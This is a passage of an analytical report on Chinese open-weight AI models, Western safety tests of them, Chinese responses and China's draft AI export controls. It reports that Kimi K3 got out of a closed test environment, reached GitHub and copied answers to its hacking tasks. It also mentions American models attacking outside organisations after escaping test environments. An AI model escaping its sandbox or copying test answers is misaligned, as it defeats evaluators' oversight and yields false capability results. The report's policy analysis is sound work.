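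The tests differ most in their assumptions about the attacker. The Shanghai team tested what a model would do for an ordinary user and acknowledged that a motivated attacker might get more out of the model. OpenAI's worst-case test is more relevant to published weights, and Concordia AI and Z.ai now take the same position in their guidance.

The Shanghai biology tests ended before Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 existed, so they can't confirm the Western findings on either model.

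### When should a developer hold the weights back?

In the yellow zone, version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework (July 2026) relies on identity checks, filters on requests and answers, and oversight of where people deploy the model. None of these applies to a downloaded copy, so *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adapts the zones to open release.

| Zone | Shanghai framework, 2025 | Concordia AI and Z.ai's guidance for open weights, 2026 |
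|---|---|---|
| Green | Deploy as usual and keep monitoring | Publish the full weights with documentation |
| Yellow | Strengthen protections and control deployment | Restrict or stage the release |
| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both | Suspend or postpone the release |

The guidance places an open-weight model in the green zone only if the risk is acceptable even after someone has removed its refusals or retrained it to do harm. This corrects the flaw in the 2025 safety scores. The guidance also sets the danger threshold at a lower level of capability for open-weight models than for closed ones. It adds a fourth factor to the three in the original framework, society's ability to cope with an attack, so a model that is too dangerous to publish this year might be acceptable once defences have improved.

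On the red zone, the guidance is clear, and a Chinese developer has now endorsed withholding weights in principle.

The yellow zone leaves developers much more freedom. They can give the model only to vetted researchers, or offer it through their own service while they decide whether to release the weights. They can also release it in stages, and the guidance cites GLM-5.3 as an example. Z.ai first let selected security companies examine the model, then opened its service to more users, and published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. The stages gave defenders some warning, but anyone could then download a model that CAISI soon called the most cyber-capable with open weights. Z.ai co-wrote the guidance, so it was judging its own release.

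Two developers could apply this guidance to the same model and reach opposite decisions. The guidance doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds should be for open weights, and it doesn't place GLM-5.3 or any other named model in a zone. It also recommends lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier, but doesn't define how far below. A developer four months behind could argue for light checks because the best closed models are stronger, while a regulator could place the same model in the yellow or even the red zone based on its exploits.

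## How have Chinese officials and companies answered the foreign test results?

Chinese officials don't appear to have responded to the foreign test results on weapons and hacking, though they have rejected American claims that Chinese companies copied American models and protested against American bans. DeepSeek and Moonshot have also said little in public about the test results. Several Chinese companies did change how they build or release their models in the second half of 2026, mainly because of hacking.

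### The replies on record

| Criticism | Chinese officials | The companies |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic on DeepSeek and biological weapons, February 2025 | General defence of open source | No known reply |
| CAISI on three DeepSeek models, September 2025 | No known reply | No known reply |
| UK AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3, July 2026 | No known reply | No known reply |
| Frontier Security on K3's behaviour in a test, August 2026 | No known reply | Moonshot declined to comment |
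| US officials on copying, April to September 2026 | Rejected the charge and threatened countermeasures | Did not respond to reporters |
| US order against federal use, October 2026 | Demanded that the US reverse it | No known reply |
| House committees' report, November 2026 | No known reply | No known reply |

On 10 February 2025, five days after the interview in which Amodei described Anthropic's test was published, the Foreign Ministry answered a question about DeepSeek's performance and low training costs, not about weapons. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China promotes open-source AI so that more countries can benefit from it, and opposed drawing ideological lines, according to Global Times' *China opposes drawing ideological lines, says FM* (2025). Anthropic later repeated its claim to Congress. In a written question that Anthropic (2025) answered, Representative Haley Stevens identified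 the model as R1, which Amodei had not done in the interview.

Officials have said much more about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In April 2026 Guo called the American accusations groundless and a smear, according to *미, 딥시크 겨냥 “중국이 AI 등 기술 탈취* in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. In July the Commerce Ministry gave its first direct answer to the charge that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 this way. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, the ministry accused Washington of a "double standard", claiming that many American companies distil from Chinese models too. It also pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

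On 8 September the FBI and two other US security agencies published a joint advisory on copying. The next day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said she hadn't read the specific reports but told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations", according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM*. The Commerce Ministry offered talks and threatened countermeasures in a single statement, according to Bloomberg's *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* (2026).

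The nearest thing to an official reply on safety came on 20 October, after the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI. American accounts describe the order as covering only DeepSeek. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said China makes sure AI remains "safe, controllable, and reliable" and that Chinese companies obey the laws of the countries they operate in. The spokesperson cited no test and did not address the worry about open weights, which is that someone outside the company will download the model and use it to break the law.

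The companies have said even less. In August the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had got out of a closed test environment supplied by UK AISI. K3 was supposed to solve hacking problems by itself, but it could still reach the code-sharing site GitHub and copied the answers from there. Frontier Security's chief executive, Yaron Singer, said that K3 lacked guardrails and that this made it "a very good hacking model". Moonshot did not immediately comment, according to Bloomberg's *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*. Four days later the company told a Chinese reporter that it would not comment, according to National Business Daily's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026).

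*House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that in April DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot also didn't immediately respond to questions about a congressional inquiry. AP's *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* reports that in September the same three companies and Z.ai didn't immediately respond to questions about the copying charge. These companies have missed several reporters' deadlines, which is more significant than missing one.

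Companies lose little by staying silent. No law requires a developer to answer a foreign test, and to rebut one convincingly it would have to publish tests of its own. The two most useful company statements about misuse, DeepSeek's warning in *Nature* and Z.ai's remark about GLM-5.3's unexpected gains in hacking, weren't replies to anyone.

### Are the testers impartial?

Nobody in Beijing seems to have set out a full case against the weapons-uplift tests, but it isn't hard to build a good one from the official complaints.

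A Chinese rebuttal would start with who runs the tests. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls against China, and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models and to assess "adversary AI systems". When CAISI released its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". DeepSeek was the only foreign developer evaluated, so the results couldn't support a claim about foreign AI in general. The same announcement also criticized DeepSeek for costing more than a comparable American model and for repeating Communist Party narratives, neither of which concerns weapons.

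American companies are also part of the problem. Anthropic made the early claim about DeepSeek and biological weapons, and later published some of the most alarming results on GLM-5.3. It has also asked Congress to make CAISI permanent so that the office can test both American and foreign models. From Beijing's perspective, an American company produces evidence against its competitors, a government office that the company lobbies for agrees with it, and politicians then propose banning the competitors' products.

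The comparison between open and closed models can also be criticized. CAISI's safeguard tests compared GLM-5.2, running without filters, with American models that had them. Any open-weight model, including an American one, would do badly in such a comparison. A separate jailbreak result for OpenAI's gpt-oss could have shown this, but the 2025 announcement did not give one.

Chinese media also say that American companies have no right to lecture anyone. In July 2026 Anthropic acknowledged putting tracking code in its programming tool Claude Code to catch people copying its models. An unnamed Chinese security expert told Global Times that this exposed the West's "politicized double standards" on AI security. National Business Daily made a better point about the K3 incident, which was that American models had attacked outside organisations after getting out of their test environments, while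 K3 had attacked nobody.

This case is strong against Lutnick's announcement and fairly strong against the comparisons of safeguards, but much weaker against the measurements of what the models can do. CAISI fixed its list of tests for DeepSeek V4-Pro in advance and gave American models the same ones. When UK AISI and CAISI compared K3 with American models, they tested the American models without their filters. If anything, this made the American models look more dangerous, because they outscored K3 on every hacking test.

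Some of the results are also easy to check. ExploitBench and K3's weights are both public, so a Chinese laboratory that distrusted the score could rerun the test and publish its own score. Outsiders can't rerun CAISI's private tests, so they have to rely on the scores CAISI reports.

Bias could also make Chinese models look safer than they are. A Commerce Department that wants to sell American AI would like Chinese models to look weak, but officials who want to ban them would like them to look dangerous. These aims conflict in tests of hacking ability, where a weaker model is also a safer one. The K3 result was therefore both good publicity for American products and reassuring about the red line. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, wrote that it challenged Washington's anxiety about Chinese open models, and National Business Daily cited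 such tests in K3's defence. If the testers did shade the result to flatter American companies, K3 is more dangerous than they reported.

Weak safeguards make a Chinese model look both badly made and dangerous, and American testers have an interest in showing both. Their safeguard results therefore need confirmation from someone without that interest. Shanghai AI Lab has provided some confirmation. It found that DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models often answered hazardous questions that most of the American models refused.

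UK AISI's part in the K3 assessment also makes it more credible, though less than it would if Britain weren't a close American ally. The institute is part of Britain's science department and has no chip controls to defend. Its response to a dispute in August also suggests that it isn't trying to discredit Chinese models. When Frontier Security blamed K3 for leaving the test environment, UK AISI replied that the environment hadn't been set up properly, according to National Business Daily.

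Shared tests would remove most of the objection. Pan Jianfeng, chief scientist of the Chinese security company 360 Group, called in July for a single international system of benchmarks whose results every country would recognise.

### How American politicians use the findings

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, chaired by Republicans Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar respectively, published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026) described an inquiry into companies that build the models into consumer apps, business software and systems holding sensitive data, and weapons were never the main subject.

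Two of the report's five findings are about how widely American companies use Chinese models and why, one is about copying, and one is about China's plans to make other countries dependent on its AI. Only the fifth is about risks from the models themselves, and its heading doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons.

The chairmen's evidence on weapons risk is about hacking, and most of it is accurate. Their foreword cites a finding by Anthropic, identified only as an American developer, that GLM-5.3 could build exploits about as well as Claude Mythos Preview. That claim is accurate for ExploitBench. The chairmen also cite NIST's assessment of the model and add that removing its safeguards would cost only a few thousand dollars in computing.

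They slightly overstate the case when they say Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. NIST's estimate of the lag supports the claim, but Epoch AI's doesn't.

The chairmen also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. They cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model. This is probably the ARTEX campaign that CrowdStrike described. Like the other ARTEX attacks, the break-ins are evidence of real harm, but they don't show how much open weights contributed to it.

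The committees are vaguer about other risks. They warn that ordinary security tests may miss problems in Chinese models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, calls this part "a bit handwavy", since the same is presumably true of any AI system.

The claims about dependence have better support but don't bear on the red lines. In August 2026, 60% of American traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The chairmen compare this dependence to reliance on Huawei's telephone equipment, which was cheap to install and very expensive to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever Beijing decides, though it could lose access to better versions later.

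The chairmen say federal investigations found that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to copy American models by collecting their answers. In April the State Department told American embassies to warn other governments that unauthorised distillation deliberately strips out security protocols, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. A copied model doesn't inherit the original's outer filters, but if The Decoder is right about K3, those filters also kept K3 from learning much about hacking. In any case, someone attacking a bank with a Chinese model gets the same help from it whether or not its developer copied Anthropic.

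The committees made 12 recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The ban would keep agencies from relying on the models but would not stop a hacker from downloading one. The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with "lawful access" to the best American closed models for training, as Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reported. Uren likes the idea because American firms will otherwise keep turning to China. The programme would also give attackers more strong models that nobody can recall, unless the American developers found safeguards that survive retraining.

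American companies are reacting to the politics as much as to the tests. Cursor, which built its coding model on Kimi K2.5, told the committees that it might phase out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk".

### What the companies changed

In November 2026 Ding and Anderson reported changes at four Chinese developers. Alibaba released its latest Qwen flagship without the weights. Moonshot reduced the offensive hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which came out in October, and Tencent did the same with Hy4 before releasing it in early November. Z.ai had reviewed GLM-5.3's security in August and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before publishing the weights.

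These measures differ considerably in strength. Alibaba keeps control of its model by withholding the weights, while retraining could undo the reductions at Moonshot and Tencent. Z.ai gave defenders time to prepare but, as far as Ding and Anderson report, didn't weaken GLM-5.3 at all.

Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety firm Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training data strikes "a good balance between cost and effectiveness", but that no method eliminates the risk. According to the news site Infobae, the South China Morning Post also doubted that the reductions would last in models that anyone with enough equipment can modify.

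### Risk, rules or revenue?

The clearest statement of concern about risk comes from Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, who previously worked at OpenAI. (He is not the Andrew Yao who signed the Beijing statement.) At an event in Hong Kong in November, he said that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would become great enough to do real harm. Z.ai's conduct also fits this explanation, since its precautions with GLM-5.3 earned it no obvious money and came two months before the government proposed any export ban.

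The timing of the other changes suggests that regulation prompted them. On 16 October the Commerce Ministry published a draft export ban that would cover AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and it required exporters to register in the meantime. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out that month and Hy4 in November, and both had lost some of the abilities the draft covers. Moonshot had published K3 in July with no reported reduction in such abilities. At the time, Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed it, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. The companies may have started work on the changes before the draft appeared, either because they knew it was coming or because they had their own concerns.

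Revenue best explains Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of its full Qwen flagship. Customers who want the model now have to use a service that Alibaba controls, and can't run it on cheaper hardware elsewhere. But the draft could also restrict foreign use of models that the government considers "world-leading", and withholding the weights would help Alibaba comply. For Moonshot and Tencent, cutting hacking abilities brings in no money directly, though it may keep their foreign sales legal.

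Z.ai probably acted mostly because of risk, and Moonshot and Tencent mostly because of rules, while Alibaba had commercial and legal reasons to do the same thing. This is a judgement from timing and incentives, because Ding and Anderson don't quote Alibaba or Moonshot on their motives. DeepSeek is hard to explain if risk alone drove the changes, because hackers are known to prefer its models, yet Ding and Anderson report no change by the company.

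Biology is a good test of the companies' motives, because the draft, as Ding and Anderson describe it, covers attacks on infrastructure, networks and military targets. A company worried about misuse in general would also reduce its models' hazardous biological knowledge, while one that was only complying with the draft would reduce only their hacking ability. The reductions Ding and Anderson describe are all in hacking. Yao's "soon" also seems too late, since Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out in July 2025 that most of the models it tested had passed its early-warning level for biology. Tencent has particular reason to act on his warning, because Concordia AI found that Tencent's Hunyuan models had become considerably riskier in biology over the year to autumn 2025.

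## Will new Chinese rules restrict open release?

As drafted, China's new export rules would slow open release only slightly. The Commerce Ministry's proposal of 16 October 2026 would require a licence to send the largest Chinese models abroad, but a developer that publishes its weights openly would get the licence automatically. But the draft would also ban exports of AI technology for generating malicious code, and if officials apply the ban to general-purpose models that can write exploits, publishing such a model would be illegal. The ministry justifies its AI restrictions by citing hacking and the need for human control, and doesn't mention biological or chemical weapons.

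### From the July meetings to the October draft

In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had led meetings with AI companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, reviewed the report in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* Reuters' unnamed sources said the limits could cover both closed and open models, though perhaps only future ones. It wasn't clear whether any limits would take effect.

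Webster found the report suggestive but not conclusive. He wrote that the government already had the power to limit open releases but hadn't used it, which suggested that officials weren't worried enough about the security risks to do so. He advised readers to watch for companies that stopped publishing their best models, and for signs that open-weight models came with government-required limits.

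By November, Alibaba had kept its flagship closed and Moonshot had cut the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Neither decision proves that the government ordered it. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed in the spring, and Webster thought that was company strategy.

In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after Moonshot launched Kimi K3, President Xi Jinping backed "open source and openness" but also warned about the pace of AI. Ten days later Moonshot published K3's weights, apparently without any objection from Beijing. The October draft is similarly mixed, putting AI models under export control but exempting open source.

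### What the ministries proposed

The Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly issued the draft, Announcement 48. It would add 40 technologies (23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine) to China's catalogue of technologies that companies can't freely export. The ministries have revised the catalogue several times since 2001. In 2020 they added algorithms, after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the American business, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

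The catalogue divides technologies into prohibited and restricted. Companies may not export prohibited technologies under any circumstances, while restricted ones are subject to conditions that the catalogue doesn't specify, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains in its translation of the 2025 edition. Other Chinese rules require a licence to export restricted technologies, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a guide by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal for companies that sell AI abroad. The firm counts 6 prohibited and 17 restricted AI technologies in the draft.

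The prohibited group includes technology for AI-assisted cyberattacks, for generating and automatically altering malicious code, and for AI agents built for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure. The restricted group includes the core technology of the most advanced models, the more capable agents, AI chip designs, and tools for finding software flaws.

The ministries have only proposed these controls so far, but an interim rule has applied since 16 October and will remain in force until the revised catalogue takes effect. Under this rule, a company must register with the Commerce Ministry before exporting anything on the draft list, including exports already under way. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, found no precedent for this in earlier revisions of the catalogue. It suggests that the ministry wants better data before deciding what to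 license.

Companies have to register if they sell a technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under the control of a foreign owner. The ministry can add other cases by notice. ChinaTalk traces the rule on foreign owners to Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents. Manus had moved to Singapore, and Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but China reversed the deal after a security review. Under the draft, a similar sale would need an export licence even if the company had moved its headquarters abroad.

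Each company judges for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form mainly covers the exporter, recipient, destination country, intended use and value of the deal, according to etnet's *商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026). Those questions suit a sale, but an open release has no particular recipient or destination. None of the main questions is about safety tests.

### Which models would need a licence?

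Press accounts give four tests for a restricted model: at least 10^26 computing operations used in training, at least two trillion parameters, a place in the world's top ten, and training on "important data". The accounts differ on how the tests combine. According to The Straits Times, under the draft a model with two trillion parameters needs a licence only if its developer also trained it on important data.

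The law firm reads the Chinese text differently, and its account is more detailed. It describes computing power, size and world-leading ability as alternative tests, so meeting any one can be enough. Important data is a separate ground for control, and its exceptions don't exempt a model that meets the size test. ChinaTalk also reads the three tests as alternatives. On this reading, a company can't avoid the size limit by training only on public data.

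**Computing power.** The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from American rules, namely President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's AI safety law. ChinaTalk reports that no Chinese model released by 20 October is thought to have reached it. The largest Chinese training runs used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold.

Chinese models can be very large and still fall below this threshold because most of them use only a small share of their parameters at a time. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per training token. A model with two trillion parameters that uses 50 billion of them for each token and trains on 40 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, far below the threshold. If it used all its parameters for every token, it would need 4.8 × 10^26, well above the threshold.

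The two-trillion test counts all the parameters, so this design doesn't help a company avoid it. ChinaTalk, citing the research group Epoch AI, names only four Chinese models that are large enough: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. But it expects the next models from DeepSeek and Z.ai to reach two trillion, and Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of 5 to 10 trillion parameters. A developer could avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion, though its model would be somewhat less capable.

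Under the draft, a model counts as world-leading if a public ranking by a mainstream testing organisation or a large industry platform places it in the global top ten. The ranking can measure overall performance, a specialised ability, usage, training efficiency or safety, so a model could need a licence because it is one of the ten safest in the world. The draft doesn't name a ranking body, and existing rankings often disagree. The test is also hard to apply to new models, because most rankings cover only models that outsiders can already use. K3 spent eleven days as a closed service, long enough to appear in a ranking, but a developer that publishes the weights on the first day has no ranking to check.

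China's internet regulator broadly defines "important data" as information that could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety if it leaked. Training a model on it brings the model under export controls, even if the data never leaves China. The rules exempt data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. They also exempt a model if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of its training data, doesn't materially improve core research abilities in the data's field, and doesn't reappear in the model's answers, provided the developer has taken the necessary security measures. For a model trained on 40 trillion tokens, 0.1% is still 40 billion tokens, or roughly 300,000 books. A model trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, could not be exported at all.

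The table applies these tests to three models, on the assumption that none was trained on core data or on enough important data to change the results.

| Model | Size | Would a new model like this need a licence? | Do the published weights need one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | Yes, because of its size | No |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | Only if it makes a world top ten | No |
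| GLM-5.2 | Probably 753 billion | Only if it makes a world top ten | No |

The last column is the same for all three because the draft excludes technology already in the public domain. Anything Moonshot has kept private about K3, such as its training code, would still need a licence.

V4-Pro could well qualify through usage, since most of the open-weight models that Americans use through the marketplace OpenRouter are Chinese, and DeepSeek's are popular. GLM-5.2 is a less certain case. Webster described it in July as the world's best open model by some measures, but closed models hold many of the top places in overall rankings. It might still make the top ten in a speciality such as coding.

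The exclusion for public technology also gives companies a reason to release models sooner. As ChinaTalk points out, if a developer publishes a model above the thresholds before the rules become final, the rules will never apply to that model.

### What counts as an export?

China's Ministry of Commerce told reporters that the deciding factor is whether restricted technology moves out of China, according to its answers reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). Someone in Brazil who uses a Chinese model through a website gets answers but not the model, so no restricted technology has left China.

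The table shows how the draft treats each way of supplying a restricted model.

| How people abroad get the model | Covered by the export rules? | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| Through a website, app or online service | No | None |
| As a lightweight version on a phone or computer | No | None |
| From a data centre abroad that the Chinese developer runs itself | Yes | Automatic |
| By receiving the weights as a customer and running them locally | Yes | Ordinary |
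| By downloading newly published weights | Yes | Automatic |
| By downloading weights that were already public | No | None |

If a foreign customer receives the weights and can run them, the law firm considers that an export subject to the rules, even if the Chinese company still owns the model. The firm also warns companies not to rely on the label "lightweight", which the ministry hasn't defined in detail.

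The draft is stricter about supplying weights to one customer than about releasing them to everyone. Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to supply a future model privately to a foreign bank, but the licence would be automatic if it put the same files on Hugging Face, where the bank and any hacker could download them. A rule designed to prevent misuse would be stricter about open release, since a developer can check who a single customer is. The draft makes more sense if the aim is to stop foreign companies from acquiring valuable technology privately while Chinese open models continue to spread.

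### How automatic is the licence for open release?

The ministry promises that companies releasing open-source technology can export it as soon as they file. The same applies to joint research with foreign partners and work on international standards. Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* gives the English wording as "proceed upon registration".

Alex Colville, who studies Chinese AI at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, says it is unclear what this will mean in practice. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) also reports his concern that the new paperwork could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and global cloud companies. The paperwork matters mostly for models that aren't public yet, because a foreign host can download the weights once they are released.

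Early signs suggest that registration is quick. On 22 October, six days after the interim rule took effect, a social media account run by China's state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open-source releases and overseas licensing. ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* reported the announcement but didn't name the models. State media had an obvious reason to publicise two smooth cases, because foreign commentators were asking whether China was about to close its models. Still, if the companies published as described, the interim rule delayed them by less than a week.

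Moonshot had also put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro online by 27 November. That model is at least as large as K3, so it is well above the size threshold. If Moonshot published it after 16 October, it had to register first, and this requirement evidently didn't prevent the release.

The draft's automatic licence wouldn't block a release, but it would give the ministry advance notice, which it didn't have before. Officials can then call the company before it publishes the model, or ask another agency to look at it. The ministry could also narrow the automatic licence in the final text or later, and it has said it will keep adjusting the catalogue.

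### Could the malicious-code ban stop a release?

The automatic licence can help only with restricted technology, because nobody can get a licence for prohibited technology. The draft's ban on AI technology that generates malicious code may therefore be its most important entry for open release. GLM-5.3 can write working exploits for a browser engine, and whether the ban covers a model like that depends on how officials interpret the ban.

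If the ban applies to technologies based on what they can do, it could cover any strong general-purpose model. The ministry's explanation gives some support to this reading. It says that such technologies "could be used" to attack infrastructure, defence and government systems, and that non-state actors might get hold of them. Any non-state actor with the right hardware can run a model whose weights are public.

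If officials judge a technology by its purpose, the ban would cover specialised attack tools but not general-purpose models. The law firm leans towards this reading. It notes that the ban's conditions refer to particular sensitive systems, and suggests that officials may classify a technology by whether it is specifically or mainly aimed at such uses. Tools that help people find software flaws are restricted rather than banned, because defenders use them too.

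The narrower reading is more likely. A model that programs well can usually write some malicious code, so the broader reading would ban the export of nearly all the best Chinese models, yet the ministry insists that most AI technology will remain free to export. But a developer that misreads the entry risks breaking the law. Caution about this may be why Moonshot and Tencent cut their models' hacking abilities.

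Even under the broader reading, the ban wouldn't cover GLM-5.3, whose weights came out in August, because the draft excludes technology that is already public. The ban would apply only to new models, and would help most if the next one was much better at hacking than the models people already have.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The ministry's only specific example of a dangerous AI technology is malicious code. Its answers about AI don't mention pathogens, toxins or weapons of mass destruction, and the law firm's guide doesn't describe any AI entry on these subjects.

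The draft bans exports of certain technology for working with disease-causing microbes, but lists it under biomedicine rather than AI. The ministry says the ban protects human health and China's biosecurity. Applying it to a language model that can explain laboratory methods would be a stretch, and a developer would reply that the model learned those methods from published papers, which are in the public domain.

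The draft could require a licence for a model with dangerous biological knowledge because of its size or ranking, but would treat it like any other large model. If the developer published the model openly, the licence would be automatic. A smaller model with the same knowledge might not need a licence. The size test is a poor measure of biological risk, since even the smaller models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the median expert on molecular biology.

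The rule on important data comes closest to covering biology. If the authorities classed unpublished pathogen data as important, a model trained on enough of it would need an export licence. If they classed the data as core, such a model couldn't be exported at all. This would fit the London signatories' wish to keep the most worrying pathogen data out of models. But the rule exists to protect Chinese data, and it exempts anything publicly available, even if it is dangerous.

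Chemistry gets even less attention, since the 40 technologies cover only AI, biomedicine and solar power. China has two other export lists, for dual-use goods and technologies, but the October draft doesn't change them.

### Release inside China

Export rules apply only when technology leaves the country, so the draft wouldn't apply if a developer gave its weights only to people in China, however dangerous the model was. This limit matters less for ordinary open releases, which anyone can download, than for models that companies share privately with Chinese customers.

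It does matter for the red lines, which make no distinction between attackers in China and abroad. The draft would not stop a person in Shanghai from downloading a model and using it against a hospital there. China has other domestic AI rules, including strict content controls and a licensing system, but Announcement 48 doesn't add a test for weapons risk to them.

### Safety or national advantage?

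The ministry gives safety as its main reason for the AI controls. It wants to prevent attacks on infrastructure, defence and government, keep dangerous tools away from non-state actors, and keep AI under human control. It says the revision is routine and not aimed at any country.

Outside analysts see more strategy in it. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors, a consultancy, told Bloomberg that it was "more than routine maintenance" and pointed out that China has a growing edge in AI, solar power and biotechnology. *中國禁止出口限制升級針對了誰？* (2026), a commentary in the Hong Kong outlet HK01, approves of the controls, arguing that China used to worry about being cut off from foreign technology but now has its own to protect. It also argues that control over Chinese technology gives China leverage in negotiations, since the United States controls the supply of chips.

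In ChinaTalk's view, the AI controls on large models, chips and computing clusters mainly protect intellectual property, while those on hacking and training data mainly protect the state. ChinaTalk adds that Xi doesn't separate the two aims, and quotes a 2020 speech in which he tied the protection of intellectual property to national security.

The details of the draft support this division. The same announcement covers solar technology, which is not a terrorism concern. The ranking test is based on whether a model leads the world, which is a measure of competitive value. The ministry also promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. That makes sense for protecting an industrial lead, but a model can still be dangerous after competitors overtake it.

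The ban on malicious-code technology is harder to explain by commercial motives, because it would forbid sales that could earn money. The ministry's worry about non-state actors also resembles the one behind the Beijing scientists' cyber clause. So safety is probably a real motive for the hacking ban. It looks secondary for large models in general, because a government that saw their weights as a serious danger would be unlikely to license their publication automatically.

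The ministries stopped taking comments on 15 November 2026. They don't appear to have issued a final version by the end of that month, so the thresholds and the automatic licence remain proposals, and only the duty to register is in force.

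## Is open release consistent with the endorsed red lines?

Nobody has shown that an open release has crossed the red line on biological or chemical weapons. But the scientists who drew that line wanted developers to prove their models safe first, and no Chinese developer appears to have published such proof for a leading open-weight model. The case against open release is stronger for hacking, because a Chinese model has completed a whole simulated attack by itself. DeepSeek and Moonshot haven't broken a promise, since neither endorsed the red lines, but Z.ai's position is more awkward because its chief executive did endorse them.

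### Arguments that open release is consistent

The simplest defence of open release is this argument:

1. The red lines rule out certain capabilities and harms, and none of them rules out publishing weights.
2. No published test shows that a Chinese open-weight model has crossed one.
3. Therefore, publishing these models has not breached the red lines.

The first premise comes from the wording of the Beijing statement. Shanghai AI Lab supported the second in July 2025 by concluding that none of the 18 models it tested had crossed a red line. A year later, a week after Kimi K3's launch, the news site Semafor wrote that Chinese open models "don't appear capable enough to do much damage yet".

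The first premise is accurate, but it doesn't show that open release complies with the weapons clause, which depends on how much a model increases people's abilities. If a model helps attackers only once they can run it without its developer's filters, publishing it causes the breach. Publication is irrelevant under the cyber clause, because a capable enough model crosses that red line even if its developer never lets anyone use it.

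The second premise is weaker than it sounds, because the biology and chemistry tests couldn't have detected a model crossing a red line. Semafor's judgement also came before GLM-5.3's browser exploits and the ARTEX break-ins.

Another defence is that one more open model changes little when people can already download similar ones. OpenAI used this argument for gpt-oss, and Reflection AI used it for Beam. Uren similarly argues that limiting access to closed models won't work because open ones are catching up too fast.

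This argument can defend only models that are no more capable than those people can already download. K3 beat the previous best open-weight model on both of the hacking tests that UK AISI and CAISI ran, and GLM-5.3 overtook K3 within weeks, so each was better at hacking than anything people could download when it came out. Even for less capable models, the argument compares the model with earlier releases, while the red line concerns how much AI as a whole has increased people's abilities.

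Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who signed the Beijing and Venice statements, has argued that openness improves safety. According to Zhao in *China, US should fight rogue AI risks together*, she said at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that open-source models like DeepSeek's let collaborators find security flaws more easily. Even Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, which argues for limits on Chinese models, concedes that Americans can inspect them and run them entirely on American hardware. Özcan and colleagues cite the wide use of open tools. GitHub, a code-sharing site, counted nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023.

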